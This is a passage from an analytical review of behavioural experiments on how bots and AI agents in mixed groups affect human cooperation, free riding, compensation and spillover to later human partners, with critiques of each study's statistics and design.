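Mutzner and colleagues estimated that a person gave 0.28 tokens more for each extra token they had given in the round before, and 0.14 more for each extra token from the others. The researchers do not state whether "the others" means the sum of their contributions or the average. If it means the sum, the estimated effect of an extra token from one other member is three times as large as if it means the average.

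The figure of 0.14 must apply to the average of the other players' contributions, because applying it to their sum makes the predictions too high. The model's constant is about 25 tokens. For a player who gave 41 tokens in a group where the others averaged 41, the model with the average predicts a next contribution of 25 + 0.28 × 41 + 0.14 × 41, or about 42 tokens, which is close to what people gave. With the sum, which is 123, it predicts 54 tokens, more than the average contribution in any round.

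Now suppose that a player's two human companions give 40 tokens each.

| Bot | Companions' total | Companions' average |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 80 | 26.7 |
| Generous | 180 | 60 |

If the bot gives 100 tokens instead of 0, the average contribution of a player's three groupmates rises by 33.3 tokens. At a response of 0.14, the player gives only 4.7 tokens more in the next round, while someone who matched the others exactly, with a response of 1, would give 33 more. The effect builds up because people partly repeat what they did before and the two other humans respond too, but by the same estimates it levels off at about 7 tokens.

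Judged by the 5-token limit, a bot that switches from giving nothing to giving everything also has a negligible effect on the next round. The effect of a label is hard to detect in an experiment where even the bot's most extreme change of behaviour has so little effect.

The label's effect can also build up over several rounds. If the AI label makes people give less in round 3, they will also give less in round 4, partly because they gave less in round 3. The model attributes that later drop to the earlier contributions, not to the label. By its estimates, a label that directly lowered everyone's contribution by one token each round would eventually lower contributions by about 1.6 tokens. Multiplying the interval for the direct effect by 1.6 gives a range from 6.0 tokens less to 4.7 tokens more. The data therefore rule out a direct effect of 5 tokens per round, but not an accumulated drop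 of that size.

### Whether behaviour matters and identity does not

The January version of the paper had the subtitle *Behaviour, Not Identity, Drives Cooperation in Mixed-Agent Groups*. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that people follow each other's contributions in the same way whether or not one member is an AI, which they call normative equivalence. They do not mean that people find an AI as trustworthy as a person or consider it a moral equal. By August they had added "Bounded" to the title, which fits because the players were anonymous, could not talk to or punish each other, and played in mostly human groups.

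The bot's behaviour had no significant effect on how much people gave. With the previous round held constant, people gave 2.8 fewer tokens with the matching bot than with the generous one (95% interval −8.2 to 2.6), and 1.1 more with the selfish bot than with the generous one (−4.5 to 6.7). These figures exclude any effect the bot had by changing the others' average, so they don't show that people gave more overall when the bot was selfish.

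The comparisons also don't show that the bots' strategies were equivalent. When converted to 90% intervals, both extend beyond 5 tokens, so they would fail the equivalence test that the label passed. The behaviour of the whole group did predict contributions, but the bot was only one of its four members.

The evidence that people followed each other equally under both labels is also weak. Their response to the others' average contribution was 0.14 when the bot was labelled AI and 0.12 when it was labelled human, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.14 to 0.11. If the response with an AI is really 0.14, the response with a supposed human could be anything from zero to 0.25. Normative equivalence is a claim about this response more than about average contributions, but the experiment measures the response much less precisely.

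Disbelief also affects the result for the label, because 44 participants doubted the description of their group. The researchers repeated the analysis without them and again found no significant effect of the label, but a smaller sample makes a significant result harder to get. A better check is to work out how large an effect the doubters could have masked. If they ignored the label completely, the interval for everyone else would widen to about −4.6 to 3.6 tokens, which still passes, but it would not pass if they acted as though they were in the opposite condition.

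The other problem is that members of a group influence each other. If one person gives generously in the first round, the other two may give more for the rest of the game, so three people in one group provide less evidence than three people in separate groups. The model includes a term for lasting differences between people but none for differences between groups. Fiala and Suetens count each group as one independent observation when they combine experiments like this one in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (2017). By that count, the 246 people who finished the ten rounds make 82 observations, or 13 to 14 per condition. That is slightly more than the average of ten in the experiments they collected, so the study is not unusually small for its field.

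How much this matters depends on how similar group members are after the model has accounted for the previous round. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the interval for the label's effect would widen to about −4.4 to 3.6 tokens. It would reach 5 tokens in either direction only if the correlation exceeded about 0.44, which seems unlikely. But a correlation of 0.2 and 44 people ignoring the label would together push it past 5.

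The safest conclusion is that labeling one member of a group of four as an AI does not cause a large drop in giving, though it may cause a modest one. Makovi and colleagues found that people cooperated less in groups they believed to be all machines. Scaled down to one machine among three partners, that penalty would be about 4 to 7 tokens here.

### What happens when people can see who gave

In other experiments, single players have influenced a group whose members could see individual contributions. Suri and Watts placed artificial players in networks, where they both raised and lowered their neighbours' contributions. Each artificial player was usually only one of a person's five neighbours, a smaller share than one bot among three companions. Being outnumbered by humans therefore can't fully explain why the bots had a weak effect.

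In *Suckers or Saviors?*, Weber and Murnighan (2008) ran two experiments with groups of four. They planted a member who contributed in all 20 rounds, and everyone could see each member's choices. In the first experiment, the other members contributed in 9.5 of the last 16 rounds, compared with 7.0 in groups without such a person. In the second, they contributed in 11.1 rounds, compared with 4.0 in groups without one.

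These comparisons exaggerate the effect because the researchers left out the most cooperative ordinary groups. In the second experiment, they excluded five groups in which somebody had contributed every time without being asked, and in the first they excluded a similar group. Including these groups raises the average for ordinary groups to about 8.3 rounds in the first experiment and 8.9 in the second. The planted members still seem to have helped, but by one or two rounds out of 16, which is probably not statistically significant in samples this small.

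In *One bad apple?*, De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) measured how selfish or cooperative people were before assigning them to groups. Conditional cooperators gave less when their group included selfish people, and the drop grew with the number of selfish members. Telling people about the mix of types in their group did not change this, so the drop does not seem to depend on knowing in advance that a selfish person is present.

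Another possible reason the bots had little influence is the low return on contributions. Weber and Murnighan also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 108 students saw only group results. When each token returned 0.75 tokens to every member, people gave much more in groups where someone contributed in every round. When each token returned 0.30, having such a person in the group made no difference to how much the others gave. Mutzner and colleagues used a return of 0.375, much closer to the lower figure. However, the students were not randomly assigned to groups with a consistent contributor, so the reanalysis only suggests that the return matters.

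The most useful change would be to show each player's contribution next to their label, and to compare these groups with others that see only the total. The comparison is needed because feedback alone can change how much people give. Across 71 studies, Fiala and Suetens found that people gave about 6 percentage points more of their endowment when they could see individual contributions, and about 12 points less when they could see individual earnings. The new groups should therefore see contributions but not earnings.

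| Explanation for the original result | Expected result when contributions are visible |
|---|---|
| People respond to behaviour and ignore the label | The generous bot raises giving relative to the selfish bot, equally under both labels |
| People care about the label but couldn't see what the AI gave | The generous bot raises giving more when it is labelled human |
| One player in four has little influence at this return | The bot's behaviour makes little difference under either label |

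If the last pattern appeared, the researchers could raise the return or add a second bot to find out whether the return or the number of bots was limiting the effect.

Telling the first two patterns apart requires testing whether the effect of the bot's behaviour differs between labels. Estimating that difference as precisely as the overall effect of the label would take about four times as many groups, or more than 300 instead of 82.

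## Free riding on generous bots and making up for selfish ones

In the game that Mutzner and colleagues used, a token is worth the same to the group no matter how much the others have given. Many joint tasks instead have a target, such as raising enough money for a village flood wall. Donations beyond the target add little, and donations that fall short of it may achieve nothing. In such tasks, people have a good reason to compensate for a bot, giving less when it gives a lot and more when it gives little.

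### The collective-risk game

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, ran a game of this kind in Brussels, mostly with university students. Six players start with 40 units each and give 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group has given at least 120 units by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it.

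An equal share is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. A player who gives nothing keeps all 40 if the other five make up the difference, but can expect to keep only 4 (10% of 40) if the group fails.

Now suppose that three of the six players are bots and that the people share the remaining cost equally.

| Each bot gives | Each person must give | Each person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 |
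| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 |

In every row, people keep more than the 4 units they could expect if they gave nothing and the group failed. Selfish people who could agree on a plan would therefore give less when playing with generous bots and more when playing with selfish ones. If they imitated the least generous bots instead, the group would fail, because six players giving 10 units each would raise only 60.

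People often seem to compensate for others in this game even without bots. In an earlier experiment with only humans, players mostly waited to see what the others did and made up the difference in the last rounds. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also asked 48 people to write a simple rule for a program that would play for them. About 41% wrote rules that gave more when the others had given little, and only 10% wrote rules that gave more when the others had given a lot.

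### Three people and three bots

For the hybrid groups, the researchers chose programs from this pool only if their groups had reached the target. They put three of these bots with three people in each of 16 groups. People knew that their group contained bots but not which players were bots.

The hybrid groups reached the target 11 times out of 16 (68.8%), compared with 8 out of 12 (66.7%) for human groups. The researchers had hoped the bots would help more groups succeed by encouraging people to cooperate. The samples are too small to show that the bots made no difference, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 33 percentage points in favour of human groups to 37 in favour of hybrid ones. The human groups also came from an earlier experiment.

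In the successful hybrid groups, the bots gave 8.48% more than the people did. If such a group gave exactly 120 units, each bot gave about 20.8 and each person about 19.2. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) point out in *The art of compensation* that people in hybrid groups kept more on average than people in human groups, and take this as a hint of compensation. It is only a hint, because these people fell less than one unit short of an equal share. The bots may also have been compensating for the people, since many of the students had written rules that did this.

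Contributions changed more than the averages show. From round 3 onwards, people in successful hybrid groups more often gave the maximum of 4 units than people in successful human groups did, but they also more often gave nothing. Their earnings also varied more. Some people may therefore have been relying on other people's contributions as well as the bots'.

After the game, 12 of the 15 people in failed groups thought the humans had given more than the bots, although the bots had given very slightly more. In successful groups, 16 of 33 people thought so. Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that people wrongly see artificial agents as more selfish than humans. The evidence for this comes mostly from the 15 people in the five failed groups, who may have been looking for something to blame. But people who believe the bots are giving less than their share are not knowingly taking advantage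 of the bots' generosity.

### A model of learning to rely on bots

The experiment tested only one level of risk, a high one. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), an early version of the paper, lists this as a limitation. Terrucha and colleagues explored other levels with a mathematical model of 100 simulated people, who choose to cooperate or defect and tend to copy others who earn more. The bots in the model cooperate with a fixed probability.

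Each group has six members and needs three cooperators. Cooperating costs a tenth of a player's endowment. With an endowment of 100 points and a 90% risk, a simulated person can expect to earn the following amounts. (The model subtracts the full cost of cooperating even when the group fails.)

| Other members who cooperate | If the person cooperates | If the person defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 10 |
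| 2 | 90 | 10 |
| 3 or more | 90 | 100 |

A player who cooperates gains 80 points if exactly two others cooperate and loses 10 otherwise. A selfish player therefore gains on average from cooperating if the chance that exactly two others will is above one in nine.

In a group of three people and three bots, people do well whether the bots always cooperate or never do. If the bots always cooperate, no person's cooperation is ever needed, so people learn to defect and keep all 100 points. If the bots never cooperate, all three people have to. Cooperating is then the better choice as long as more than a third of the population does it, and if everyone does, each person ends with 90 points.

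Bots that cooperate some of the time can leave people worse off than bots that never help. In the model's formulas, the bots in a group either all cooperate or all defect. Suppose they cooperate 60% of the time. A person can then change the outcome only in the other 40%, and gains by cooperating only if more than about 53% of the population cooperates. If people stop cooperating, groups succeed 60% of the time and each person earns 64 points on average, 26 fewer than when people all cooperate beside bots that never help. Terrucha and colleagues found a similar dip in groups of three people and three bots. At high risk, success was high when the bots rarely or nearly always cooperated, but lower in between.

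When the groups had four bots and two people, the simulated people did not cooperate at all. By the formulas, their cooperation could never have changed whether the group reached its target, although Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people had relaxed their efforts too much. The four bots all made the same choice. If they cooperated, the group reached the target without the people, and if they didn't, two people were too few to reach it. Bots that chose separately would sometimes leave a group one cooperator short, which would give people a reason to help.

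Whether the bots seem useful also depends on whether they replace people or are added to a smaller group. At high risk, replacing some members of a six-person group with cooperative bots tended to lower the success rate, and adding bots to a smaller group of people helped only if the people couldn't have reached the target alone. At low risk, the bots raised the success rate in both cases, and people cooperated about as much as before.

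The 2022 experiment compared hybrid groups of three people and three bots with groups of six people, and the two kinds of group succeeded about as often. The bots were a great help compared with having only three people, who would each have had to give all 40 of their units to reach 120.

Terrucha and colleagues say that the experiment supports their model, but it tested only one level of risk and had no groups of three people for comparison. The simulated people in the model copy whoever earns more and have no sense of fairness, so they make up for selfish bots only out of self-interest. Real people might do so for other reasons. Another model, *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026), suggests that fewer bots are needed to sustain fair divisions of money if they adapt their behaviour than if they are always generous. That result also still needs to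 be tested with people.

### Helpful and misleading ratings

People can also compensate through the information they share. In *Stigmergic influence of simple bots on human cooperation in digital environments* (Bassanetti, Cezera and colleagues, 2026), groups of five searched a table of 225 cells, each hiding a value from 0 to 99. In each of 20 rounds, every player opened three cells and gave each one 0 to 5 stars. Cells with a larger share of the stars appeared darker on everyone's screen.

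A player's score was the value of the cells they opened, whatever ratings they gave. The best player in a session received €20, the second €15 and the other three €10 each, so rating cells honestly helped a player's rivals.

In the study, 70 people played in all-human groups and 115 played with four bots each, thinking that the bots were people. There were four kinds of bot:

- Collaborators gave more stars to better cells.
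- Defectors gave more stars to worse cells.
- Neutral bots gave every cell the same number of stars.
- Optimised bots looked for very good cells, kept returning to them and gave stars only to cells worth more than 50.

People scored 0.56 of the maximum when playing with four collaborator bots and 0.31 with four defector bots. But as the number of collaborators rose, more people gave misleading ratings. These people used the bots' honest ratings while sending their supposed rivals to poor cells. With more defectors, more people rated honestly or neutrally.

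This looks like making up for selfish partners, but it could also be self-interested. When everyone else marks the wrong cells, a player's own honest ratings darken the good ones and help that player find them again. Bassanetti and colleagues suggest that people rated honestly partly for this reason.

Compensation alone doesn't explain some of the results. People were most honest with the optimised bots, whose ratings were very reliable. People in all-human groups scored about as well as those with one collaborator and three defectors, but their mix of honest, neutral and misleading raters was like the mix among people with four collaborators. If unhelpful group members were enough to make people honest, the all-human groups should have had more honest raters.

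The samples were also small, with only ten people playing with four collaborators and ten with four defectors, so one person changing strategy would shift the percentage for that condition by ten points. The all-human sessions took place in a different laboratory eight months after the others, and the participants were younger, averaging 20 years old compared with 26.

The payment rule may matter more than the bots. *Deception or collaboration*, a summary by the Toulouse research institute IAST, reports on an earlier version of the experiment with only human players. Most people collaborated when everyone received the same reward, but when they competed, they mostly gave neutral or misleading ratings. The bot experiment used only competitive pay, so helpful bots might not make people more deceptive in a team with a shared reward.

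### How a bot that gives nothing can help

Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023), in *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, studied 624 people in 152 networks. Each network was a line of five players, A–B–C–D–E. In each of ten rounds, every player received 30 units to give to their neighbours. Players couldn't keep any of these units and earned only what their neighbours gave them.

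The main experiment had 496 people in 120 networks, most of which included one hidden bot. Reciprocal bots gave away all 30 units every round. After the first round, they divided the units in proportion to what each neighbour had just given. Stingy bots gave nothing.

A player's position strongly affects how much they earn. A can exchange only with B, but B can choose between A and C. If B receives 20 units from each of them, B has only 30 and can't return 20 to both. In networks without bots, B and D earned the most and the players at the ends earned the least.

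A stingy bot at C changes this because B learns that giving to C brings nothing back and can give all 30 units to A instead, who can give 30 in return. D and E can do the same, so the line splits into two equal pairs. But a stingy bot at B leaves A with no one to exchange with, while C, D and E form a shorter line in which D has the advantage.

Shirado and colleagues measured people's satisfaction after the game on a scale from −3 to 3. The averages without a bot differ because they leave out or give less weight to people in the position the bot would take.

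| Position of the stingy bot | Average satisfaction without a bot | Average satisfaction with the stingy bot |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.59 | 1.10 |
| B or D | 0.35 | −0.16 |

The central stingy bot made people more satisfied but did not raise their earnings. Average earnings fell from 223 to 207 units, a difference that was not significant. The loss was small because people gave more to each other as the game went on.

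The increase in average satisfaction is uncertain, because the study's one-sided test gave p = 0.044 and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. It is much clearer that satisfaction shifted between positions, rising from −0.43 to 1.36 for people at the ends of the line and falling from 1.62 to 0.81 for B and D. The averages also leave out the person the bot replaced, who might be worse off in a real network.

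People gave the stingy bot little or nothing in return, which on its own looks like imitation, but they also gave each other more, which looks like compensation. The bot had much the same effect as removing C from the network, so its benefit is more like that of the 2020 bots that helped people cut ties than that of setting an example.

Reciprocal bots seemed to have the opposite effect. Without a bot, people left 23.5% of their units unused. That rose to 29.1% with a reciprocal bot at C and 32.9% with one at B or D, but fell to 20.0% with one at an end. With the bot at C, the extra waste came to about 17 units per person over the game. The bot's rule may have encouraged people to hold units back, because two neighbours who both halved their gifts would still receive the same amounts from it. But no one could gain directly from holding back, so this was mostly waste rather than free riding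 in the usual sense.

In 32 further networks, Shirado and colleagues told 128 people which player was the bot. Average satisfaction with stingy bots was 1.05, compared with 1.10 when the bots were hidden. The 95% interval extends about 0.55 points on either side of this difference, which is roughly as large as the central bot's benefit, so the experiment can't rule out that disclosure removes most of that benefit.

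### Telling free riding from a sensible division of effort

Giving less when a generous bot is in the group is free riding if it leaves someone else worse off. In the collective-risk game, it doesn't necessarily do so, because the group needs only 120 units and anything more would be wasted. If no human receives the bots' earnings, people can let the bots contribute more without harming anyone, as long as the group still reaches the target. In the game used by Mutzner and colleagues, each token a person keeps leaves the group half a token worse off, so giving less would be free riding.

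In some tasks, doing the opposite of what others do helps everyone, so a person who moves away from the agents isn't exploiting them. For example, a driver who takes the emptier of two roads has a faster journey and also relieves the crowded one. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment with this kind of choice, in which 240 people shared 24 groups of 20 with language-model agents.

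A person who relies on bots can still free ride on other people. If three bots give 72 units in total, the three people need to give 48, or 16 each. If one of them gives only 4, the other two have to give 22 each, which is more than an equal share in a group without bots. Comparing the bots' average with the people's average would not show this, so researchers need to look at how the people divide the amount left after the bots contribute.

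Giving more alongside a selfish bot isn't evidence of public spirit either, because at a 90% risk it also raises a selfish person's own expected earnings. A lower risk would make a better test. In the model's example, the risk is 5% and a group of three people and three bots is one cooperator short. A person who contributes gives up 10 points to raise everyone's expected earnings by 5, so on average she loses 5 while the other two people gain 5 each. A selfish person would refuse, but someone who wanted to do her part for the group might contribute.

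Researchers could also vary who receives the bots' earnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* found that people share more with a machine when a human gets its money. People who rely on generous bots only when this costs no human money are probably dividing the effort sensibly. They are better described as free riding if they rely on the bots just as much when another person loses money.

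People's expectations would also help show why they give nothing. Someone who gives nothing while expecting the group to reach the target is relying on the others, but someone who expects the group to fail may have given up. Fernández Domingos and colleagues asked people in hybrid groups to predict the total in the pot after every round, and have published their data.

People might also give less because they see bots as less deserving of help. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* found that this was largely why people helped less when they knew their network included bots. To separate this motive from compensation, an experiment would need to vary how much a bot gives when people know it is a bot. People who are compensating should give more when the bot gives less, whereas people who see it as less deserving have no reason to.

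## What people carry from a bot partner to the next human

A bot could affect people it never deals with by changing how its partners later treat other humans. This effect is called norm spillover. For example, someone who has just spent ten rounds exploiting a bot, or losing money to one, may treat the next person differently.

The largest test comes from Harrell and Traeger, who ran their experiment twice, with 2,053 and 2,118 people. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a programmed partner, labelled as a bot or a person, and then ten more with a new partner. The researchers told everyone that the new partner was another participant, but in about 4% of cases nobody else was available, so a program played tit-for-tat instead.

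Over the first ten rounds, people increasingly took advantage of bots that always cooperated, and the gap between how much they cooperated with these bots and with supposed humans who played the same way widened. When the partner always defected, the gap closed, and by round 7 of the first experiment people were cooperating more with the bot than with the supposed human. They may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or tolerating behaviour from a machine that they would not have accepted from a person.

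### The label and the behaviour both carried over

The table shows how the first partner affected the odds of cooperating with the new human partner.

| First partner | Compared with | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a bot | Labelled a human | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Played tit-for-tat | Chose at random | 3.11 | 1.93 |
| Always cooperated | Chose at random | 1.86 | 1.60 |
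| Always defected | Chose at random | No difference at first | No difference at first |

People whose first partner always defected started the second phase cooperating about as often as those whose first partner chose at random, but their cooperation then fell faster.

The label's odds ratios imply that someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time would cooperate 42% of the time in the first experiment and 53% in the second. A tit-for-tat partner would raise the same person's rate from 60% to 82% in the first experiment and 74% in the second. The average for a whole group changes less than these model estimates for one person, because some people nearly always cooperate or defect regardless of what happened to them before.

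Harrell and Traeger found no significant interaction between label and behaviour, so a bot's strategy seems to have carried over about as strongly as a supposed human's. Multiplying the odds ratios for label and behaviour therefore gives their combined effect. The odds of cooperating with the next person were about 1.5 times (first experiment) and 1.4 times (second) as high after a tit-for-tat bot as after a supposed human who chose at random. For a bot that always cooperated, the figures were 0.9 and 1.2, so the increase from its cooperation and the decrease from the bot label roughly cancelled out.

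Tit-for-tat probably did better than constant cooperation because people couldn't defect against it and get away with it.

The estimates control for how often each person cooperated in the first phase. Because people cooperated less with bots, controlling for it removes any part of the effect that came from getting used to defecting. The full effect of the label is therefore probably larger than the estimates in the table.

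A more serious limitation is that no group went straight to the human game without a first partner, so the experiments can't show whether playing with a bot made people less cooperative or playing with a supposed person made them more cooperative. Similarly, tit-for-tat raised cooperation only in comparison with a partner who ignored everything the participant did. Comparing human and bot partners is appropriate for a company replacing human staff with software, but not for one adding software where people previously dealt with nobody.

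### Did people think the second partner was a bot too?

At the end of the first experiment, participants rated how strongly they believed each partner was a real person, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those whose first partner was a bot rated their second partner, who was nearly always a real person, 0.29 points lower than the others did. They may have cooperated less because they suspected they were facing another machine. If so, their lower cooperation would be the ordinary machine penalty, not spillover.

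The way Harrell and Traeger formed pairs may have encouraged this suspicion. In the first experiment, they matched people from the same condition. Two people who had both just faced a bot that always defected might cooperate so little at first that each took the other for the same kind of bot.

In the second experiment, the researchers paired people regardless of their history. Those who had started with a bot were no longer more suspicious of their new partner (their suspicion was 0.11 points lower, which was not a significant difference), but they still cooperated less. Controlling for suspicion did not change the main results of either experiment. The suspicion ratings are imperfect, since people gave them after the game and may have decided that a partner was a bot because the partner had played badly.

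The second experiment was also better randomised, because the software assigned each person to a condition separately. In the first, everyone in a session of about 50 people was in the same condition. That left only about five sessions per condition, so one unusual session could have distorted the result for its condition.

The better estimate of the effect on one individual is therefore 0.74 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.89). The 0.48 may still be informative about workplaces where everyone deals with bots all day. In the first experiment, two people who had both previously had bot partners could reduce each other's cooperation, and something similar might happen among coworkers.

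### Empathy explains about a third of it

Harrell and Traeger thought people might feel less empathy for a bot and then carry that attitude into the next game. In the second experiment, they asked participants how much compassion they felt for their partner and how hard they were trying to see things from the partner's point of view. Participants answered after learning what the partner was but before playing.

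People felt less empathy for a bot, and those who felt less empathy for their first partner cooperated less with their second. When the researchers added empathy to their model, the label's odds ratio moved from 0.74 to 0.82, which reduces its effect by about a third on the model's logarithmic scale.

Even that third is uncertain. Compassionate people may feel more empathy for any partner and also cooperate more with everyone, which would link the two without any carry-over. The researchers did not measure how empathetic people were in general. They did ask about empathy again before the second game, and those answers could show directly whether a bot leaves people feeling colder towards the next human, but their mediation analysis uses only the first set of answers.

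Other explanations could account for the rest. Harrell and Traeger suggest that a bot may seem more predictable than a person, so moving from a bot to a human feels riskier than from one human to another. Asking people what they expected their new partner to do would have tested this.

### The gains faded within a few rounds

In the second experiment, the benefit of having met a tit-for-tat partner was gone by round 5 with the new person, and the benefit of a partner who always cooperated was gone by round 3. The harm from a partner who always defected appeared by round 4 and lasted until the end.

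The gains may have faded because the new partner could have come from any condition, and people soon began responding to that partner's own choices. In the first experiment, where the new partner had the same history, the benefit of tit-for-tat did not fade. Good habits may therefore last longer when both people have learned them. The delayed harm is harder to explain. People who had played with a partner who always defected were willing to start again with someone new, but they may have given up sooner when that person did not cooperate.

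The researchers don't report that the effect of the bot label faded in a similar way. But the second experiment took people 13 minutes on average, so an effect that lasted until the end lasted only minutes. Mutzner and colleagues studied smaller groups and found that the AI label made no significant difference to how participants later treated a supposed group member.

### Letting an unfair person off

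People can also support cooperation by paying to punish those who act selfishly. In *AI-induced indifference*, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025) tested whether unfair treatment by an AI makes people less willing to do so. In the first game, an AI or a human gave the participant an unfair share of money or tasks. In the second, the participant could give up some money to punish a different player, a human who had behaved unfairly.

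| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b, a year after it | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3, with real consequences | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

The rates are much higher from experiment 2a onwards, probably because the researchers added a fair player who gained when the participant punished the unfair one, so punishing also rewarded someone who deserved it. The gap between the two conditions was similar in all four experiments, at 7 to 13 percentage points. In the last experiment, the first game was about dividing time and the second was about dividing money, so the effect can carry over between different kinds of situation.

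Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in blame. People blamed the AI less than a human for the same unfair treatment, and those who assigned less blame were less inclined to punish injustice afterwards. This is in slight tension with Dolan's finding that people pay to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans, although people may punish a machine without blaming it as they would a person.

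The word "indifference" implies that the AI made people care less, but the experiments would give the same results if unfair treatment by a person made people angry and keen to punish the next offender, while unfair treatment by an AI had no effect. Telling these two explanations apart requires a comparison group that skips the first game. Harrell and Traeger also point out that no participant met a fair or neutral AI, so the experiments can't separate the effect of an AI's unfairness from the effect of dealing with any AI.

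### Sharing less and judging more harshly

In *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality* (Pisch, Undorf and colleagues, 2025), 158 people worked on a difficult language task with either a human or an assistant based on a language model. They then decided how much money to give another person in dictator games and took tests of their automatic associations. Working with the language model reduced prosociality, but only among women. The analysis suggests that women came to doubt that the assistant meant well.

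The difference between women and men needs to be confirmed in a larger study before anyone relies on it. If about half of the participants were women, each condition had around 40 of them, enough to reliably detect only fairly large effects. Harrell and Traeger, with 26 times as many people, found no sign in either experiment that the bot label affected women and men differently. Their bots couldn't talk, though, so an effect that depends on conversation might not have shown up.

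Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) found in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* that a two-and-a-half-minute conversation affected how people judged someone else afterwards. In two experiments, 1,261 people worked with a partner on a funny caption for a photo. The partner was always GPT-4, labelled either as an AI or as a person called Alex. Participants then rated a caption by "Taylor", supposedly another participant, from 1 to 10.

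People who had worked with the AI rated Taylor lower, by 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, the difference was 0.24 when participants thought Taylor would see the rating and 0.21 when they thought only the researchers would. A difference of 0.24 means that if one person is drawn at random from each condition, the one who worked with the AI gives the lower rating about 57% of the time. The two groups were equally likely to suspect that Taylor was a bot, which makes this result easier to interpret than that of Harrell and Traeger's first experiment.

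During the conversation, people were more demanding and less warm towards the AI, though about as polite. Tey and colleagues conclude that the demanding attitude carried over to Taylor. But people also asked the AI for more captions than they asked Alex for. A separate group of 946 judges found captions from the two conditions equally funny, which rules out a difference in average quality. Still, the best of a larger set of captions tends to be funnier, and people who have seen more captions may hold Taylor to that standard.

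All participants also rated the same caption, "Im bearly full!", which is missing an apostrophe. People who had just worked with an AI may have been less forgiving of that error. Repeating the experiment with many captions, including polished ones, would show whether people had become harsher judges in general. Tey and colleagues did not test how long the effect lasts, but they suggest that a break between talking to an AI and evaluating a person might reduce it.

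### When the bot is still in the room

An AI on a team can change how people treat each other while they work, because they deal with it and with each other at the same time. The influence can be as small as a change in word choice. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026) had 97 people answer customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT, set to be either warm or formal. An interviewer then talked to each person for about five minutes. Each utterance by a participant contained an average of 3.00 words that their own version of ChatGPT had used, compared with 2.79 words that the other version had used with someone else.

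The difference is statistically significant but tiny, about one extra word in every five utterances. The paper's estimate of roughly one extra word per 20-word utterance is too high for these averages. The experiment shows that an AI's wording can carry over into a later conversation between people, but not that people treat each other better or worse.

In a second experiment, Riedl and colleagues gave 20 teams of three or four people a puzzle and an assistant that played recorded hints. The hints were either helpful or useless, and the voice sounded either human or robotic. Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, even though most people did not regard it as part of the team. Teams given useless hints used words like "we" a lot when the voice was robotic, as if they had united against the machine, but rarely when it was human. Each version had only five teams, so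 this contrast is a hypothesis for a larger study to test. The researchers acknowledge that printed instructions would probably influence a team's language similarly.

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), by Nia Nixon and colleagues, looked more directly at how teammates respond to each other. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students spent about 18 minutes discussing whether to send a rescue team after a stranded climber. Seventeen teams had three students, and 16 had two students and a chatbot running on Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

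The chatbot talked more than anyone else in all 16 of its teams but added less new information than the students did. Students in those teams took up their teammates' ideas about a third less than students in teams without a chatbot (0.065 against 0.098, based on the similarity of their messages' content). This gap did not grow during the discussion, so the researchers think the chatbot had its effect from the start. Students in the chatbot teams also felt less belonging (4.58 against 5.27), though that difference was only borderline significant.

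The teams with a chatbot also had one fewer human, which could by itself change how people respond to each other. Testing teams of two students without a chatbot, or three students with a chatbot, would help separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of having fewer humans.

The more the chatbot dominated the conversation, the less valued the students felt (correlation −0.52). With 16 teams, the 95% interval runs from about −0.81 to −0.03, so the true link could be strong or almost absent. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, also notes that the researchers never varied how much the chatbot talked, which leaves open the possibility that a quieter one would have done no harm.

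### A robot that admitted mistakes

An earlier experiment gives some reason to think that what a machine says matters. Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, put 153 people into 51 groups of three, each with a small humanoid robot. Each group played 30 rounds of a game of building railway routes, and a round succeeded only if every member, including the robot, completed their part.

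In some groups, the robot made a vulnerable remark after each round, such as admitting a mistake, telling a personal story or making a joke. In others, it made a neutral remark about the task or said nothing.

| Robot | Average time each person spent talking |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 254 seconds |
| Neutral | 124 seconds |
| Silent | 120 seconds |

Groups with the vulnerable robot talked more than the neutral groups, and most of the extra talk was between the humans. Compared with people in the neutral groups, they also spent more and more time responding to each other as the game went on, and they more often described their group as fun and positive. Every group had three people, so group size can't explain these differences.

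A robot that made neutral remarks did not get people talking more than a silent one, so the content of the remarks made the difference. But people shared the talking more equally among themselves when the robot spoke, whichever kind of remarks it made, than when it was silent. Traeger and colleagues did not test groups without a robot, and a humanoid robot sitting silently at the table may itself make people uncomfortable. The experiment therefore shows that some robots are better for conversation than others, but not that a group is better off with a robot than without one.

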